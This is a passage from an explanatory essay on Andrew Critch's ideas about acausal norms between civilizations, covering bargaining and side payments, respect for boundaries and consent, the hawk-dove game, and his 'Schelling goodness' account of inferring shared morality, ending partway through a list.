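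Equal division can be wasteful too. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing some tokens that Bob values more. They could both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. In the example with A and B, suppose the utilities measure what each would pay, and B really does value the resource at 1,000. An equal split gives A 5 and B 500. If B takes the whole resource and pays A 500, each has 500. Payment also makes lying expensive, since a B that really valued the resource at 10 would be paying 500 for it. But this is a trade, and it needs something that A and B can use as money.

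The product also may not give Dai the single utility function he had in mind. Suppose A and B can't divide the resource. Giving it to either one makes the product zero, while tossing a coin gives expected utilities of 5 and 500 and a product of 2,500. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a gamble to each of its outcomes. And if the coin lands in B's favour, tossing it again would still give a higher product than letting B have the resource. To abide by the result, the merged agent has to take account of the chance that A had before the toss. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, part of Garrabrant's series, calls such a preference for fairness non-local, because it depends on what happens in other possible worlds.

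*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* describes another procedure, which rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, then adds them. This cancels B's inflation, but in the example every split then sums to 1, so the procedure doesn't determine which one to pick. Even this kind of scaling requires specifying which outcomes are possible. A commenter on Critch's essay notes that some ways of scaling also depend on how likely each outcome is, which in turn depends on what the civilizations do after they merge.

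### Do norms come first?

Critch concludes that handling boundaries is more fundamental than handling utilities. He adds that even if a simple global utility function exists, somebody would have to check that no group of civilizations could merge to oppose and overthrow it. Suppose civilizations A and B would together get benefits worth 8 by merging with each other, but only 7 by merging with everyone. They would then have a reason to stay out of the larger merger.

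This shows that merging needs a procedure and that the parties can't find it by maximizing a combined function they don't yet have, but not that acausal society would have many norms, or familiar ones. Civilizations could agree on one rule, such as maximizing the product of everyone's gains, and then follow the merged function in everything else. One could call this rule a norm, but Dai's view would need almost no change. Respecting other people's homes would then be good only when it helped maximize the merged function.

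Whether to merge also matters less without contact, because a civilization that nobody can reach can decline to merge. Two companies, by contrast, may need a law to prevent one from absorbing the other by force.

A better argument for norms, which Critch doesn't make in his reply, is that the alternative is harder to carry out. Dai's first step is to work out one's ultimate values, which humans haven't managed. His last step requires an estimate of everyone else's values, along with weights for them all. A civilization can adopt a rule against stealing before it has done any of this, and it can cooperate on that rule with others whose remaining values it doesn't know. This makes norms likely among civilizations that are still uncertain about their values. It gives much less reason to expect them among civilizations that have finished the work and have computing power to spare. Those civilizations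 might keep the norms for convenience or replace them with a merger.

### The temptation to let others comply

Civilizations have to keep their agreements whether they merge or adopt norms. In a trade, B's help depends on A's. A general norm has no such condition unless something adds one.

Suppose each civilization loses 1 by following a norm, and gains 10 if all the others follow it, 5 if half of them do, and so on. Each ends up with 9 if everyone complies and 0 if nobody does, but a single violator among compliers gets 10. Whatever the others do, A saves 1 by breaking the norm, unless its own compliance makes theirs more likely. Compliance is worthwhile for A only if it raises the expected share of compliers by more than ten percentage points. A faced the same test with B as its only partner, but now it has to find a connection with a tenth of all civilizations.

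Some norms give people no incentive to break them. If two people want to meet in Paris and one has set off for the Eiffel Tower, the other gains nothing by going somewhere else. Critch's loop, in which common behavior becomes approved and approved behavior becomes common, works well for such conventions. It works less well for a norm against stealing, because a thief can benefit from everyone else's honesty.

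Critch expects any very popular acausal norm to have some followers who value it in itself and others who treat it as a means to something else. He adds that evolution and discussion can turn either attitude into the other. Civilizations that value honesty in itself don't need a reward for being honest. But if they are honest with everybody, they give others no reason to be honest and are easy to exploit.

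Proofs could supply the missing condition. In Critch's theorem, a single defector would prevent sound reasoners from proving that everyone cooperates, so every member's choice matters. But a society of all civilizations almost certainly includes some violators, so "everyone complies" would be false. The civilizations could instead try to prove that at least 90 percent comply, but then one more violator would hardly ever make a difference, and A would be tempted again.

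They could instead restrict the agreement to civilizations that use a particular decision procedure. One proof could cover them all, without anyone having to simulate or even list them. But if the members want to withhold benefits from A when it doesn't use the procedure, they have to know something about A in particular, which brings back modelling individual agents, though not simulating them. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* is more sceptical about proofs in general, objecting that searching for them is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the arguments naturally far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects that some other mathematics will justify cooperation between agents who reason alike.

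Excluding violators raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to be able to identify them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines that the partners in acausal normalcy are all those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, so that anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement is automatically expelled. The review warns that humans may already have become defectors through their treatment of animals, and that others may treat humans badly in turn. To respond in this way, other civilizations would need to know or guess how humans behave.

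If they judge each civilization separately, they need a model of A good enough to tell whether it sincerely follows the norm or plans to back out at the last moment, which is what simulation was for. They could instead judge whole classes, such as all civilizations at a certain stage of development, which takes much less computation but weakens the incentive to comply. If a class has a thousand members and others reward it in proportion to how many comply, A's compliance raises the proportion by 0.1 percentage points. With the numbers above, A gains 0.01 from this increase and loses 1 by complying.

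A class can adequately substitute for an individual if its members reason alike. A's decision to comply is then evidence that many others in the class are deciding the same, and it may raise the proportion A expects to comply by far more than a tenth of a point. Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on this kind of evidence. A also has less reason to think it can safely be the exception, because the civilizations most like it will be having the same thought. However, the members have to reason alike about whether to comply. Civilizations might all conclude by the same simple argument that stealing is bad, and then decide in very different ways whether to steal. Even if A knew they agreed about the norm, it could then infer almost nothing about how its own compliance is related to theirs.

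Critch's own reasons for complying are more practical. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argues that a civilization known to follow simple, agreeable norms has more potential partners, and that others may see it as a promising partner instead of a threat to contain. It also avoids the harms of defection, which include retaliation and the continuing burden of having enemies who might have cooperated. These are good reasons for a civilization that might one day meet others, since it can't be sure what they will have learned about its past, but they don't apply directly to civilizations that will never meet.

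A commenter on the essay challenged Critch on this by asking about stealing from civilizations with which one has no causal connection. It isn't obvious what this would involve, but the nearest equivalent may be to benefit from their compliance with shared norms and give nothing back. The commenter doubted that Critch had given any argument that such stealing is bad rather than good. Successful civilizations might still apply the habits they had learned from dealing with their neighbours to this case.

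Critch replied that people will eventually settle on a notion of causation based on computation, and that morality will then need no special treatment of the acausal case. Elsewhere in the comments he says that other civilizations could write proofs about humanity without simulating it, so human actions would matter in ways that ordinary causation doesn't capture. But a civilization that free rides loses by it only if others can prove that it does and treat it differently as a result. Their proof must be about that civilization, or about a class whose members choose as it does.

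## Respect for boundaries and consent as the likeliest shared norm

Civilizations have to arrive at the same norm before they can comply with it or cheat on it. Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are the most likely candidates.

### What a boundary is and how to respect one

A boundary, in Critch's sense, is an approximate causal separation between regions of some space, which may be physical or abstract. *Acausal normalcy* gives six examples:

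- a cell membrane
- a person's skin
- the fence around a family's yard
- the firewall around a local computer network
- the distance that two social groups keep from each other over a long period
- a national border

The examples come from an earlier series of posts. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as some kind of layer that separates a living system from its environment. The boundary is not an arbitrary rule, and the system's opinion doesn't determine where it is. Critch refers to living systems rather than agents to include, for example, a country whose government is too divided to act as a single agent.

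Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch compares a norm of getting his consent before entering his home with a norm of looking up each season's fashions and copying them. Many people find the fashion norm shallower, and he says this is because it has less to do with respecting a boundary.

He thinks similar norms apply to minds, companies and civilizations. If someone lets you influence their beliefs, you should give them true and helpful ones. One company shouldn't have unrestricted access to another's bank accounts. Aliens should somehow get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Civilizations with no causal contact with humanity should also get its consent before invading its surroundings with copies of themselves, their ideas or their artifacts.

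A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* finds it simpler to talk about preferences. People want strangers to stay out of their homes much more than they want strangers to dress well, and one could even say that a cell wants to keep its membrane intact.

The two accounts disagree when someone cares strongly about something on another person's side of a boundary. Suppose a man hardly minds people cutting across his lawn but can't bear his neighbor's clothes. If only the strength of preferences counts, the clothes matter more than the lawn. If boundaries count, the neighbor may wear what he likes, and people should still ask before crossing the lawn. Most people would probably side with the neighbor about the clothes, which supports Critch. But they would probably also forgive someone who crossed the lawn without asking, because the owner hardly minds, so boundaries may matter partly as a guide to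 what people want.

That guide is useful to agents who can't communicate. An observer can see where someone's skin is and keep away from it without knowing anything about their tastes, but can't know when they would welcome a touch without knowing what they want.

### Somewhere to walk away to

Boundaries may also fill a gap in bargaining theory. Results called folk theorems show that a huge range of outcomes can be stable when players can make commitments to each other, or meet repeatedly and build reputations. Nash's bargaining solution picks one outcome, but it needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. A utility function has no natural zero, so the disagreement point also determines what counts as a gain.

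Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of a resource, and each one's utility equals its share. Each can get 0.2 without a deal. If x is A's share, the product of their gains is

(x − 0.2)(1 − x − 0.2) = (x − 0.2)(0.8 − x).

This is largest when x is 0.5, so they split the unit equally. Now suppose B can cut A's fallback to 0, perhaps by destroying what A would live on. The product becomes x(0.8 − x), which is largest when x is 0.4. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6, even though B never has to destroy anything.

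In this example, B gains half of whatever its threat would take from A's fallback, minus half of whatever carrying out the threat would take from B's own. If each side can cut the other's fallback to 0, they split the unit equally again, but both get nothing if the talks fail. They may also have spent resources on the ability to make threats.

Nash recognized in 1953 that what happens during a negotiation can change the parties' fallbacks, meaning what they get if they don't reach a deal. *«Boundaries», Part 1* gives the example of a business negotiation in which one party makes an unacceptable threat, and the other might have them arrested instead of just going home. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, and for many people the protected place is their home. Norms against threats and against interfering in other people's homes therefore simplify bargaining elsewhere.

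Critch lists three things that can protect an agent's boundary. The boundary may be physically strong enough that the agent can disengage and use what it has inside. If it isn't, a social convention may protect it. If there is no such convention, the agents might still have agreed to respect each other's boundaries if asked behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which of them they would be. Critch suggests that in this last case they may already have agreed acausally, which connects his work on bargaining with acausal normalcy.

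A boundary gives the party inside it a useful fallback only if that party can survive on what the boundary contains. A commenter on the post suggests that perfect cooperation dissolves boundaries, and asks whether there is one between a cell and its mitochondria, the structures that supply most of its energy. A mitochondrion still has membranes as a boundary, but they don't give it a useful fallback because it can't survive on its own.

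Another commenter doubts that people would agree on a fallback even behind a veil of ignorance, and gives the example of Steve, who sincerely believes that heretics deserve eternal torture. Steve rejects any fallback that leaves heretics alone, which is the only kind the heretics would accept. The commenter is writing about how people could agree on what an AI should do, but the difficulty is general. Steve still objects if the veil hides only his position in society. If it also hides his moral beliefs, he wouldn't recognize the person who agrees as himself. So not everyone would agree to a norm of respecting boundaries, though most parties might still choose it.

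Civilizations without contact can't wreck each other's territory, but they can still make threats, because they care about what happens elsewhere. If A cares about animal welfare, B could threaten to fill its own territory with miserable animals unless A makes more paperclips. This lowers A's disagreement point (how well A does if they fail to agree) without crossing any of A's boundaries, and a norm that lets B do as it likes in its own territory would even seem to protect the threat.

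One could reply that the animals have skins, so B would be violating their boundaries. This reply works only if the norm covers animals inside B's territory as well as civilizations. B could also threaten to destroy something that has no boundary of its own, such as a landscape A finds beautiful. To rule out all such threats, civilizations would need a further norm against making things worse by another civilization's values just to gain leverage. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* mentions a work of fiction in which agents coordinate acausally on a norm of roughly this kind.

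### The formal definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary mathematically. He divides the complete state of the world at each time t into four parts:

- Vₜ, the viscera, which is whatever is inside the living system.
- Aₜ, the active boundary, through which the inside affects the outside.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, through which the outside affects the inside.
- Eₜ, the environment, which is everything else.

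For a person, V might be the brain, A the muscles and P the sense organs. If the boundary were perfect, the brain and the environment would affect each other only through the muscles and the senses. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket, approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because he distinguishes the outward channel from the inward one.

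He measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount that learning Y tells you about X when you already know Z. The leaks in each direction are

Infil = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

where Agg combines the amounts for different times, for instance by averaging them. Infiltration is how much the environment helps to predict the system's next state, for someone who already knows the current state of its inside and its boundary. Exfiltration is how much the inside helps to predict what happens outside, for someone who already knows the current state of the boundary and the environment. If both are zero, nothing bypasses the boundary.

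Data that passes a firewall's inspection adds nothing to infiltration, because it goes through the passive boundary. But suppose someone hides a wireless link inside the network that copies in one random bit from outside at each step, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Average infiltration is then one bit per step.

The inside and the boundary count as a living system only if they also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Critch represents these decisions by a rule that predicts the system's next internal state and action from V, A and P alone. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero.

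The decision rule lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it, so consent in this sense doesn't require language or a mind.

This definition covers burglary better than fraud. A lie enters through the ears, which are part of the passive boundary, so it does not increase infiltration. The victim's decision rule also works as before, but on false information. Critch's norm of giving people true and helpful beliefs therefore requires more than his formal notion of consent.

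*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a 2023 post that defends Critch's idea, tries to count deception as a boundary violation. It treats "angle shooting" in poker, such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount, as boundary-breaking because it upsets the other players' predictions. But an unlucky card or a surprise party also upsets predictions, so surprise alone can't show that anyone has done wrong.

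The measure also depends on how the environment is expected to vary. If nothing outside ever changed, learning about the outside would tell you nothing new, so infiltration would be zero wherever you drew the boundary. Even a paper wall would count as a perfect barrier if nothing ever pushed on it. To tell a strong boundary from an untested one, an observer has to consider what would happen if something did push.

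### From noticeable boundaries to a focal point

Critch thinks that respect for boundaries may be a Schelling point, or focal point, for living systems in general. He labels this as speculation but suspects that there is a theorem behind it. His argument has four steps:

1. Agents that last need boundaries.
2. Any observer can notice a boundary, whatever the observer values.
3. An agent considering a norm about something so noticeable can easily expect others to consider it as well.
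4. Such a norm is therefore a focal point.

Lasting agents plausibly need boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* points out that systems which act to preserve themselves tend to last longer, and so become more common. But this only gives an agent a reason to protect its own boundary. A fox, for example, needs its own skin intact but lives by breaking the skins of rabbits. For a norm to protect everyone, agents also need a reason to respect each other's boundaries.

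Noticeability matters because agents with different histories may have few concepts in common. Critch defines boundaries using only information and causation, which he expects to be meaningful to many kinds of agents. Fashions depend on local tastes, so a distant civilization would have no reason to think about ours.

However, observers who share the concept may draw the lines in different places. Cells, people, families and countries have nested boundaries, and a norm has to specify whose consent counts when they conflict. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* also uses Markov blankets, and concludes that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes items in the environment. On that view, taking someone's notebook might sometimes count as interfering with their mind.

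Boundaries are also harder to locate for agents that reason acausally. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of a procedure wherever that procedure is running. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* observes that such an agent treats everything running the procedure as itself, so its boundary lies in a space of possible algorithms as well as in physical space. Two distant copies of one program are then one agent by the algorithmic boundary but two by the physical one, so it is unclear whether one copy needs the other's permission to change it.

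Boundaries also change with time and circumstances. A commenter on the post gives the examples of a baby, who has no separate boundary before conception and acquires one gradually, and a dying person, who gradually loses their agency. Two people locked in a tiny closet can hardly maintain any personal space, but they still have to get along. The commenter concludes that people should ask which boundaries would serve them in their situation, instead of treating boundaries as fixed before they coordinate. If that's right, agents can't find the norm simply by looking for boundaries, because they also have to agree on where the boundaries belong.

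A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* asks when to disregard a spurious boundary, and gives most software patents and badly drawn national borders as examples. Others add that people sometimes say they are "setting a boundary" to manipulate someone. A theory that couldn't identify bad boundaries would reward whoever claimed the most territory. Critch's causal definition rules out some of these claims, since announcing a boundary doesn't separate anything. But an unjust border may still separate two regions effectively if it is guarded.

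Critch suggests thinking of three everyday norms for each of his six boundaries. He says it's easy to imagine many other people reflecting on each of the eighteen norms too, because the boundary behind it is so noticeable. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* quotes the economist David Friedman, who describes property in a similar way. Friedman does nothing if a neighbor grows ugly flowers, but he retaliates if the neighbor dumps garbage on his lawn. He would also refuse to pay a small tribute to prevent the dumping, even if legal defenses would cost him more. He thinks civil order rests on an elaborate network of Schelling points, including the line between one person's land and another's.

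This is good evidence that boundaries can be focal points among people who share a street, but distant civilizations could coordinate on other noticeable things instead. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* finds a central role for boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and sees little compelling mathematics to support it. The reviewer adds that acausal norms might depend on cosmic circumstances that humans know nothing about. For example, if most civilizations hated logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against such spirals that no human had thought of.

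Another commenter says that Critch should have left boundaries out of the essay, because neither it nor the earlier series justifies them well enough. The commenter also questions whether boundaries have much to do with acausal reasoning, since negotiation theory works almost the same way for agents in contact. The complaint about the essay is fair, since Critch says in it that he is skipping the argument. But the series does connect boundaries to acausal reasoning, because agents who can't communicate especially need focal points.

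The argument from noticeability has a larger gap. Civilizations could all notice boundaries and still adopt different norms about them, such as "ask before crossing" or "cross whenever you can."

### The hawk-dove game

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize. A Hawk fights for the prize, while a Dove shares it with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. In *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, the prize is worth b and the loser of a fight incurs a penalty of c, with c greater than b. Two Hawks get (b − c)/2 each on average, and two Doves get b/2 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets b and the Dove gets nothing.

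Let b be 4 and c be 10. If every animal is either a Hawk or a Dove, evolution leads to a population with 40 percent Hawks and an average payoff of 1.2. Animals can do better by following a convention about ownership. The strategy that biologists call Bourgeois is to fight as the owner of a resource and retreat as an intruder. If everyone follows it and each animal is the owner half the time, there are no fights and the average payoff is 2.

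The opposite convention, in which owners give way and intruders are ready to fight, works equally well in the game. Again there are no fights, and the average payoff is 2. The payoffs below are for a single animal using each strategy when all the others follow one of the conventions.

| Strategy | Everyone else follows "owner keeps" | Everyone else follows "owner yields" |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps | 2 | −0.5 |
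| Owner yields | −0.5 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always Dove | 1 | 1 |

Under either convention, an animal does worse by deviating, so agents can't tell which convention to adopt just by noticing who owns what.

In nature, however, animals nearly always favor the owner. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* mentions butterflies, damselflies and social spiders that retreat from a resident even if they might have won a fight. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* calls the reverse convention almost nonexistent and says the game can't satisfactorily explain this unless owners and intruders also differ in some other way. For example, owners might value the property more, or it might be easier to defend than to capture.

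These differences seem likely to be common elsewhere too. Residents often know their territory better than newcomers do and have put work into it. If owners always had to yield, nobody would have much reason to build or plant anything. Evolution might still leave a population stuck with that convention. Suppose that each takeover costs the newcomer 1. Where owners yield, the average payoff falls to 1.5, but any animal that breaks the convention on its own does even worse. Civilizations that reason about the two conventions could see that "owner keeps" is better, and they would choose it if they had to choose one together.

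This supports Critch's conclusion, but it relies more on what ownership does for agents than on how noticeable ownership is. His 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, also appeals to consequences. It lists upholding stable, legible resource boundaries and preferring consent to seizure among the things civilizations would call good if they were trying to give the same answer.

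The outcome also depends heavily on how strategies spread. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, agents meet in pairs and copy whichever strategy does better in the encounter, and a population of Hawks and Doves ends up all Hawks. With the payoffs above, a Hawk also does better than a Bourgeois player it meets, averaging 0.5 to the Bourgeois player's −1.5. Respect for ownership would therefore fail among agents who imitated whoever beat them.

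It would also fail if fighting did little harm. With c at 2 instead of 10, an intruder who attacked an owner could expect a payoff of 1, so retreating would no longer make sense. In the game, a side that can cross a boundary unharmed has no reason to hold back. One critic of Critch's proposal makes a similar point about human life, saying that boundaries hold because the people inside would do serious damage to anyone who crossed them. *The continuing evolution of ownership* describes an economic tradition with a related view, in which people respect each other's possessions to avoid having to fight in defense of their own.

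*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* suggests another pressure toward respecting boundaries. Poker players leave tables where others are allowed to cheat, so honest players end up together and benefit. The post compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where groups that cooperate outcompete groups that don't.

Both explanations depend on contact, since animals must be able to fight and poker players must be able to change tables. Civilizations that never meet can't do either. The evidence from animals and markets makes it likely that many civilizations have some respect for boundaries among their own members, and so would recognize the norm, but it doesn't show that they have any reason to follow it toward civilizations they can't reach.

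### Consent between parties who can't ask

Consent involves more than the "owner keeps" rule, under which a butterfly leaves if it finds a resident. With consent, a guest can ask to come in and the owner can say yes. Acausally separate civilizations can't ask or answer, and Critch says only that they should obtain consent "in some fashion".

A distant civilization can't trespass in the ordinary sense. It could invade Earth's surroundings with copies of itself only if someone here worked out what it was like and built the copies. They might do so because they had reasoned that the civilization would reward them, or punish them if they refused.

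A few people could build the copies against everyone else's wishes, and humanity has no agreed way of consenting as a whole, so the fact that humans did the building wouldn't show that humanity had consented. The norm would then apply partly to the builders, who should ask other people first. It could also apply to the distant civilization, which shouldn't adopt a policy of rewarding or punishing people for acting without the others' consent.

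A could try to work out what B would say if asked, but this hypothetical consent is weaker than actual consent. In one of Critch's examples in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Alex wants to hug his boss, in a culture where people ask before touching each other. Even if the boss would have said yes, she might object to Alex deciding this for her. Errors also add up across many cases. If A acts toward a thousand civilizations and is 95 percent sure that each would agree, it should expect that about fifty would have refused.

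A safer rule is to treat silence as refusal. For most purposes this doesn't restrict A, because A can't reach B anyway. The rule matters when A wants to do something at home that concerns B, such as simulating B's inhabitants. The simulation doesn't cross B's boundary under the formal definition. It runs in the environment and follows from the environment's earlier state, so exfiltration is zero even if A learns everything B's inhabitants would prefer to keep private.

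People do care about that kind of privacy. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett of someone selling a used computer who hopes for 500 to 800 dollars. They would normally get about 550, but a buyer who can read the seller's face sees that the seller is happy with the offer and pushes the price lower. The post treats the seller's thoughts as protected by a boundary.

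Acausal traders, however, have to predict each other. A norm of complete mental privacy would make such trade impossible, so civilizations that wanted to cooperate would need an exception for the parts of their reasoning that others have to know. Reasoning about broad norms requires a smaller exception than simulation does, because one civilization can work out that many others would object to theft without learning what any particular one is thinking.

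Critch also wants people to consent to the norms themselves, so he asks readers to take time to consider whether they like the idea of acausally agreeable norms affecting their judgment, and so have a chance to reject the norms. He expects civilizations to disagree internally about what the norms are. He thinks the norms probably allow slow progress, because nearly everyone would prefer norms they could discover before having to follow them.

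This kind of consent doesn't need communication. A distant civilization can discover a norm only through its own reasoning, and it can decide not to adopt it. But if others would respond by refusing to cooperate, the civilization is no freer to decline than a country threatened with an embargo.

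## Schelling goodness: how a norm might be inferred from what everyone would guess

A civilization that can't ask others what they approve of has to work it out alone. Critch's fullest account of how it could do so is *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which turns moral questions into guessing games. It asks, for example, how a huge and varied population would answer the question of whether stealing is bad if all its members were trying to give the same answer. Calling an act Schelling-good means predicting that such a population would answer "good", which is different from calling the act good.

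The players can answer only "good" or "bad", and Critch leaves both words undefined. He relies on the observation that calling a kind of behavior good tends to encourage it, compared with calling it bad. The verdicts are pro tanto, meaning that they count for or against an act without settling whether it is right overall. If lying is bad in this sense, a lie counts against a plan, but the plan may still be worth carrying out.

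### Three meetings in Paris

Critch introduces the idea with three versions of the meeting in Paris. In version A, you have lost the bag containing your phone and computer. The other person may have sent you a time and place, and may believe you have read the message, so you don't know whether they are guessing too. In version B, the familiar one, the network has failed for everyone, and each of you knows that the other knows this, and so on. Philosophers call this common knowledge.

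Critch expects readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but with much more confidence in version B. Once two people know they are both guessing, the tower only has to be a slightly more likely choice than other places, because anyone who notices this has a reason to go there.

Version C adds ten people picked at random from everyone alive in 2026. Everyone in the group tries to go where the largest part of the group will go, and they all know this. Critch thinks most readers will feel even more confident, and ordinary statistics explains part of the increase. For example, if each person independently picked the tower with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 people would pick it with probability about 0.75, and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.98.

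The rest comes from what Critch calls the Schelling participation effect. Crossing Paris takes time, so people won't set out unless they are fairly sure of the answer. A larger group makes the favorite easier to predict, so more people set out and the group grows again.

Now suppose people go to the tower only if they are at least 70 percent sure that most participants will go there. The probability is 68 percent with five participants and 71 percent with seven, so everyone goes if they all expect seven or more participants, and nobody goes if they all expect five or fewer. Critch allows for such a threshold, and says the process also needs a good starting point, such as a landmark that stands out. Without one, the same feedback can lead everyone to stay home.

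A larger group reduces the effect of who happens to be in it, but not your uncertainty about what people in general prefer. If each person picks the tower with probability only 0.4, a majority of 101 people rejects it with probability 0.98. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that each person's probability of picking the tower is 0.6, and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.4. Your confidence that the tower will win is then 55 percent with 11 people and just under 60 percent with 101, and it never rises above 60 percent however large the group is.

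In Paris, you can reduce this doubt by recalling what visitors usually know about the city. Nobody has comparable experience of other civilizations. You can imagine a hundred of them and guess what each would say, but these guesses are not independent samples. They all come from your own mind, so a mistaken view of what civilizations tend to approve would probably bias them all in the same way.

Critch acknowledges the danger of projecting one's own intuitions onto imagined aliens. His main safeguard is to ask which norms a civilization would need to function, instead of what aliens value. This is sensible, but it means that any confidence about the cosmos has to come from the argument about what civilizations need, not from imagining more civilizations.

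### Asking the whole cosmos

Critch's general definition applies to any multiple-choice question Q and any population P. The Schelling version of the question, written S(P,Q), is which answer members of P would choose most often if they answered separately, with little or no communication, and it was common knowledge that they were all trying to give the population's most common answer. The Schelling answer to Q is the correct answer to S(P,Q).

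It can be easier to guess how most people would answer a question Q, if they were all trying to give the same answer, than to answer Q itself. If someone asks you whether Asia is big, you may wonder what they are comparing it with. If they ask what most people would say when trying to agree, you can be confident that the answer is yes. Defining an answer this way is circular, since the respondents are guessing the outcome of their own guesses, but they can use the content of Q as a starting point.

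The cosmic version, C(Q), is S(G,Q), where G contains all plausible forms of intelligent civilization. Its members share, according to Critch, the experience of belonging to a civilization that survived and grew, but they have no landmarks or history in common. When Q is whether some conduct is good or bad, its Schelling answer in G is a cosmic Schelling norm. Critch cites earlier work that used the idea of coordinating with aliens by guessing to choose radio frequencies for contact.

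The game is hypothetical, but Critch thinks one can make true or false claims about how real agents would play it, just as someone on a cliff path can correctly think that they would drown if they fell. He doesn't claim that civilizations are actually playing the game, or that they have common knowledge of anything.

Every two-choice question has a cosmic answer unless exactly half the population would give each reply, which Critch considers very unlikely. So even if you can think of good arguments on both sides and don't know the answer, there probably is one. But since 50.1 percent is enough, the definition also assigns answers to questions on which civilizations would be almost evenly split. Such an answer would barely help one civilization predict what another thinks.

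### The argument about stealing

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines as violating another party's resource boundaries, without permission, in a way that "predictably destabilizes anticipations of control and possession". The other party can be any agent or part of a system capable of mutual coordination. He excludes predation and parasitism where they are stable patterns that the parties already expect.

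The argument also uses scale invariance. A norm is scale-invariantly adaptive if it helps groups survive, grow or reproduce at successive levels of organization, such as within a village, between villages and between nations. Civilizations with such norms tend to have larger populations, so they have more influence on the most common answer in G.

The argument has five steps.

1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad." Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay where it put them. A bacterium can't survive if its chemical pathways interfere with each other too much, and computer programs can crash if they ignore each other's claims on memory. Most civilizations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against stealing.
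2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good." In a civilization that openly encouraged theft, everyone would spend a great deal on guarding their resources from everyone else. The only exceptions Critch can find have no separate parts with plans of their own, or use "stealing" to mean something else.
3. This difference is itself easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and general, while the case for it needs special circumstances.
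4. Respondents who want to match each other will choose the answer with the simple argument, and will expect others to do the same.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

Stealing may still benefit the thief. If A steals something from B that is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, A gains 1 but the pair loses 1. Critch holds that such benefits have little influence on the cosmic answer, because they don't help the larger group that contains both A and B. The five steps establish only what is likely, unlike the proof of Payor's lemma, and Critch accepts that a more complex argument could lead the population to a different answer.

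He uses the same steps to argue that mutually beneficial trade is good. A body lives because its cells exchange resources, and a tumor that grows at the body's expense tends to kill its host. He also expects honesty, healing, lying and killing to be easy to judge.

Other questions are harder, such as Critch's example of whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. Critch suspects the cosmic answer is "bad," but the question involves sex and maleness, which depend on the biology and history of one species. A commenter adds that a civilization may need certain institutions before it can express some norms, such as one against letting a single authority decide what counts as true.

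### Recognizing a norm, endorsing it and following it

A cosmic norm doesn't need many followers. Critch imagines that 1 percent of the population somewhat follows the norm "X is good" and gains slightly from it, 99 percent has no norm about X, and practically nobody follows "X is bad." If it is easy to work out that "X is good" is the more useful norm, that norm could still be the cosmic answer.

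He gives a human example from the communities where he grew up. If a survey there had asked whether premarital sex was good or bad, and told people to match everyone else's answer, they would have answered "bad" and been confident of winning. Most of them were having premarital sex anyway, so they recognized the norm without adhering to it. Adhering would have meant making some real effort to follow the norm, and endorsing it would have meant communicating that they thought it good.

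The example also shows why a Schelling answer doesn't settle a moral question. In those communities, "bad" would have won the survey, and no single member could have changed that. Someone could accept this and still think premarital sex was harmless.

Critch says he doesn't assume moral realism, usually understood as the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. But he suggests that cosmic Schelling norms amount to a limited form of it. For a fixed population, C(Q) has the same correct answer whichever member considers it. That answer still depends on there being minds that make judgments, and it could change if the population were different. A very broad population should reduce the influence of local prejudices, but what it would say could still differ from what is right.

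Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested asking the cosmic population whether you should act on your own sense of morality or on the cosmic Schelling answer. He guessed that it would choose your own morality, since the argument for that is simpler. If he is right, the population would agree that its answers shouldn't be binding. Critch replied that he wants people to take cosmic norms into account among other considerations, without letting them determine everything.

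### When a simple argument misleads

Critch also describes a case in which the simplest reasons point the wrong way. Suppose the population would answer a question as follows:

- 10 percent say "good" for a simple reason.
- 20 percent say "bad" for a simple reason.
- 70 percent say "good" for a reason that is hard to understand.

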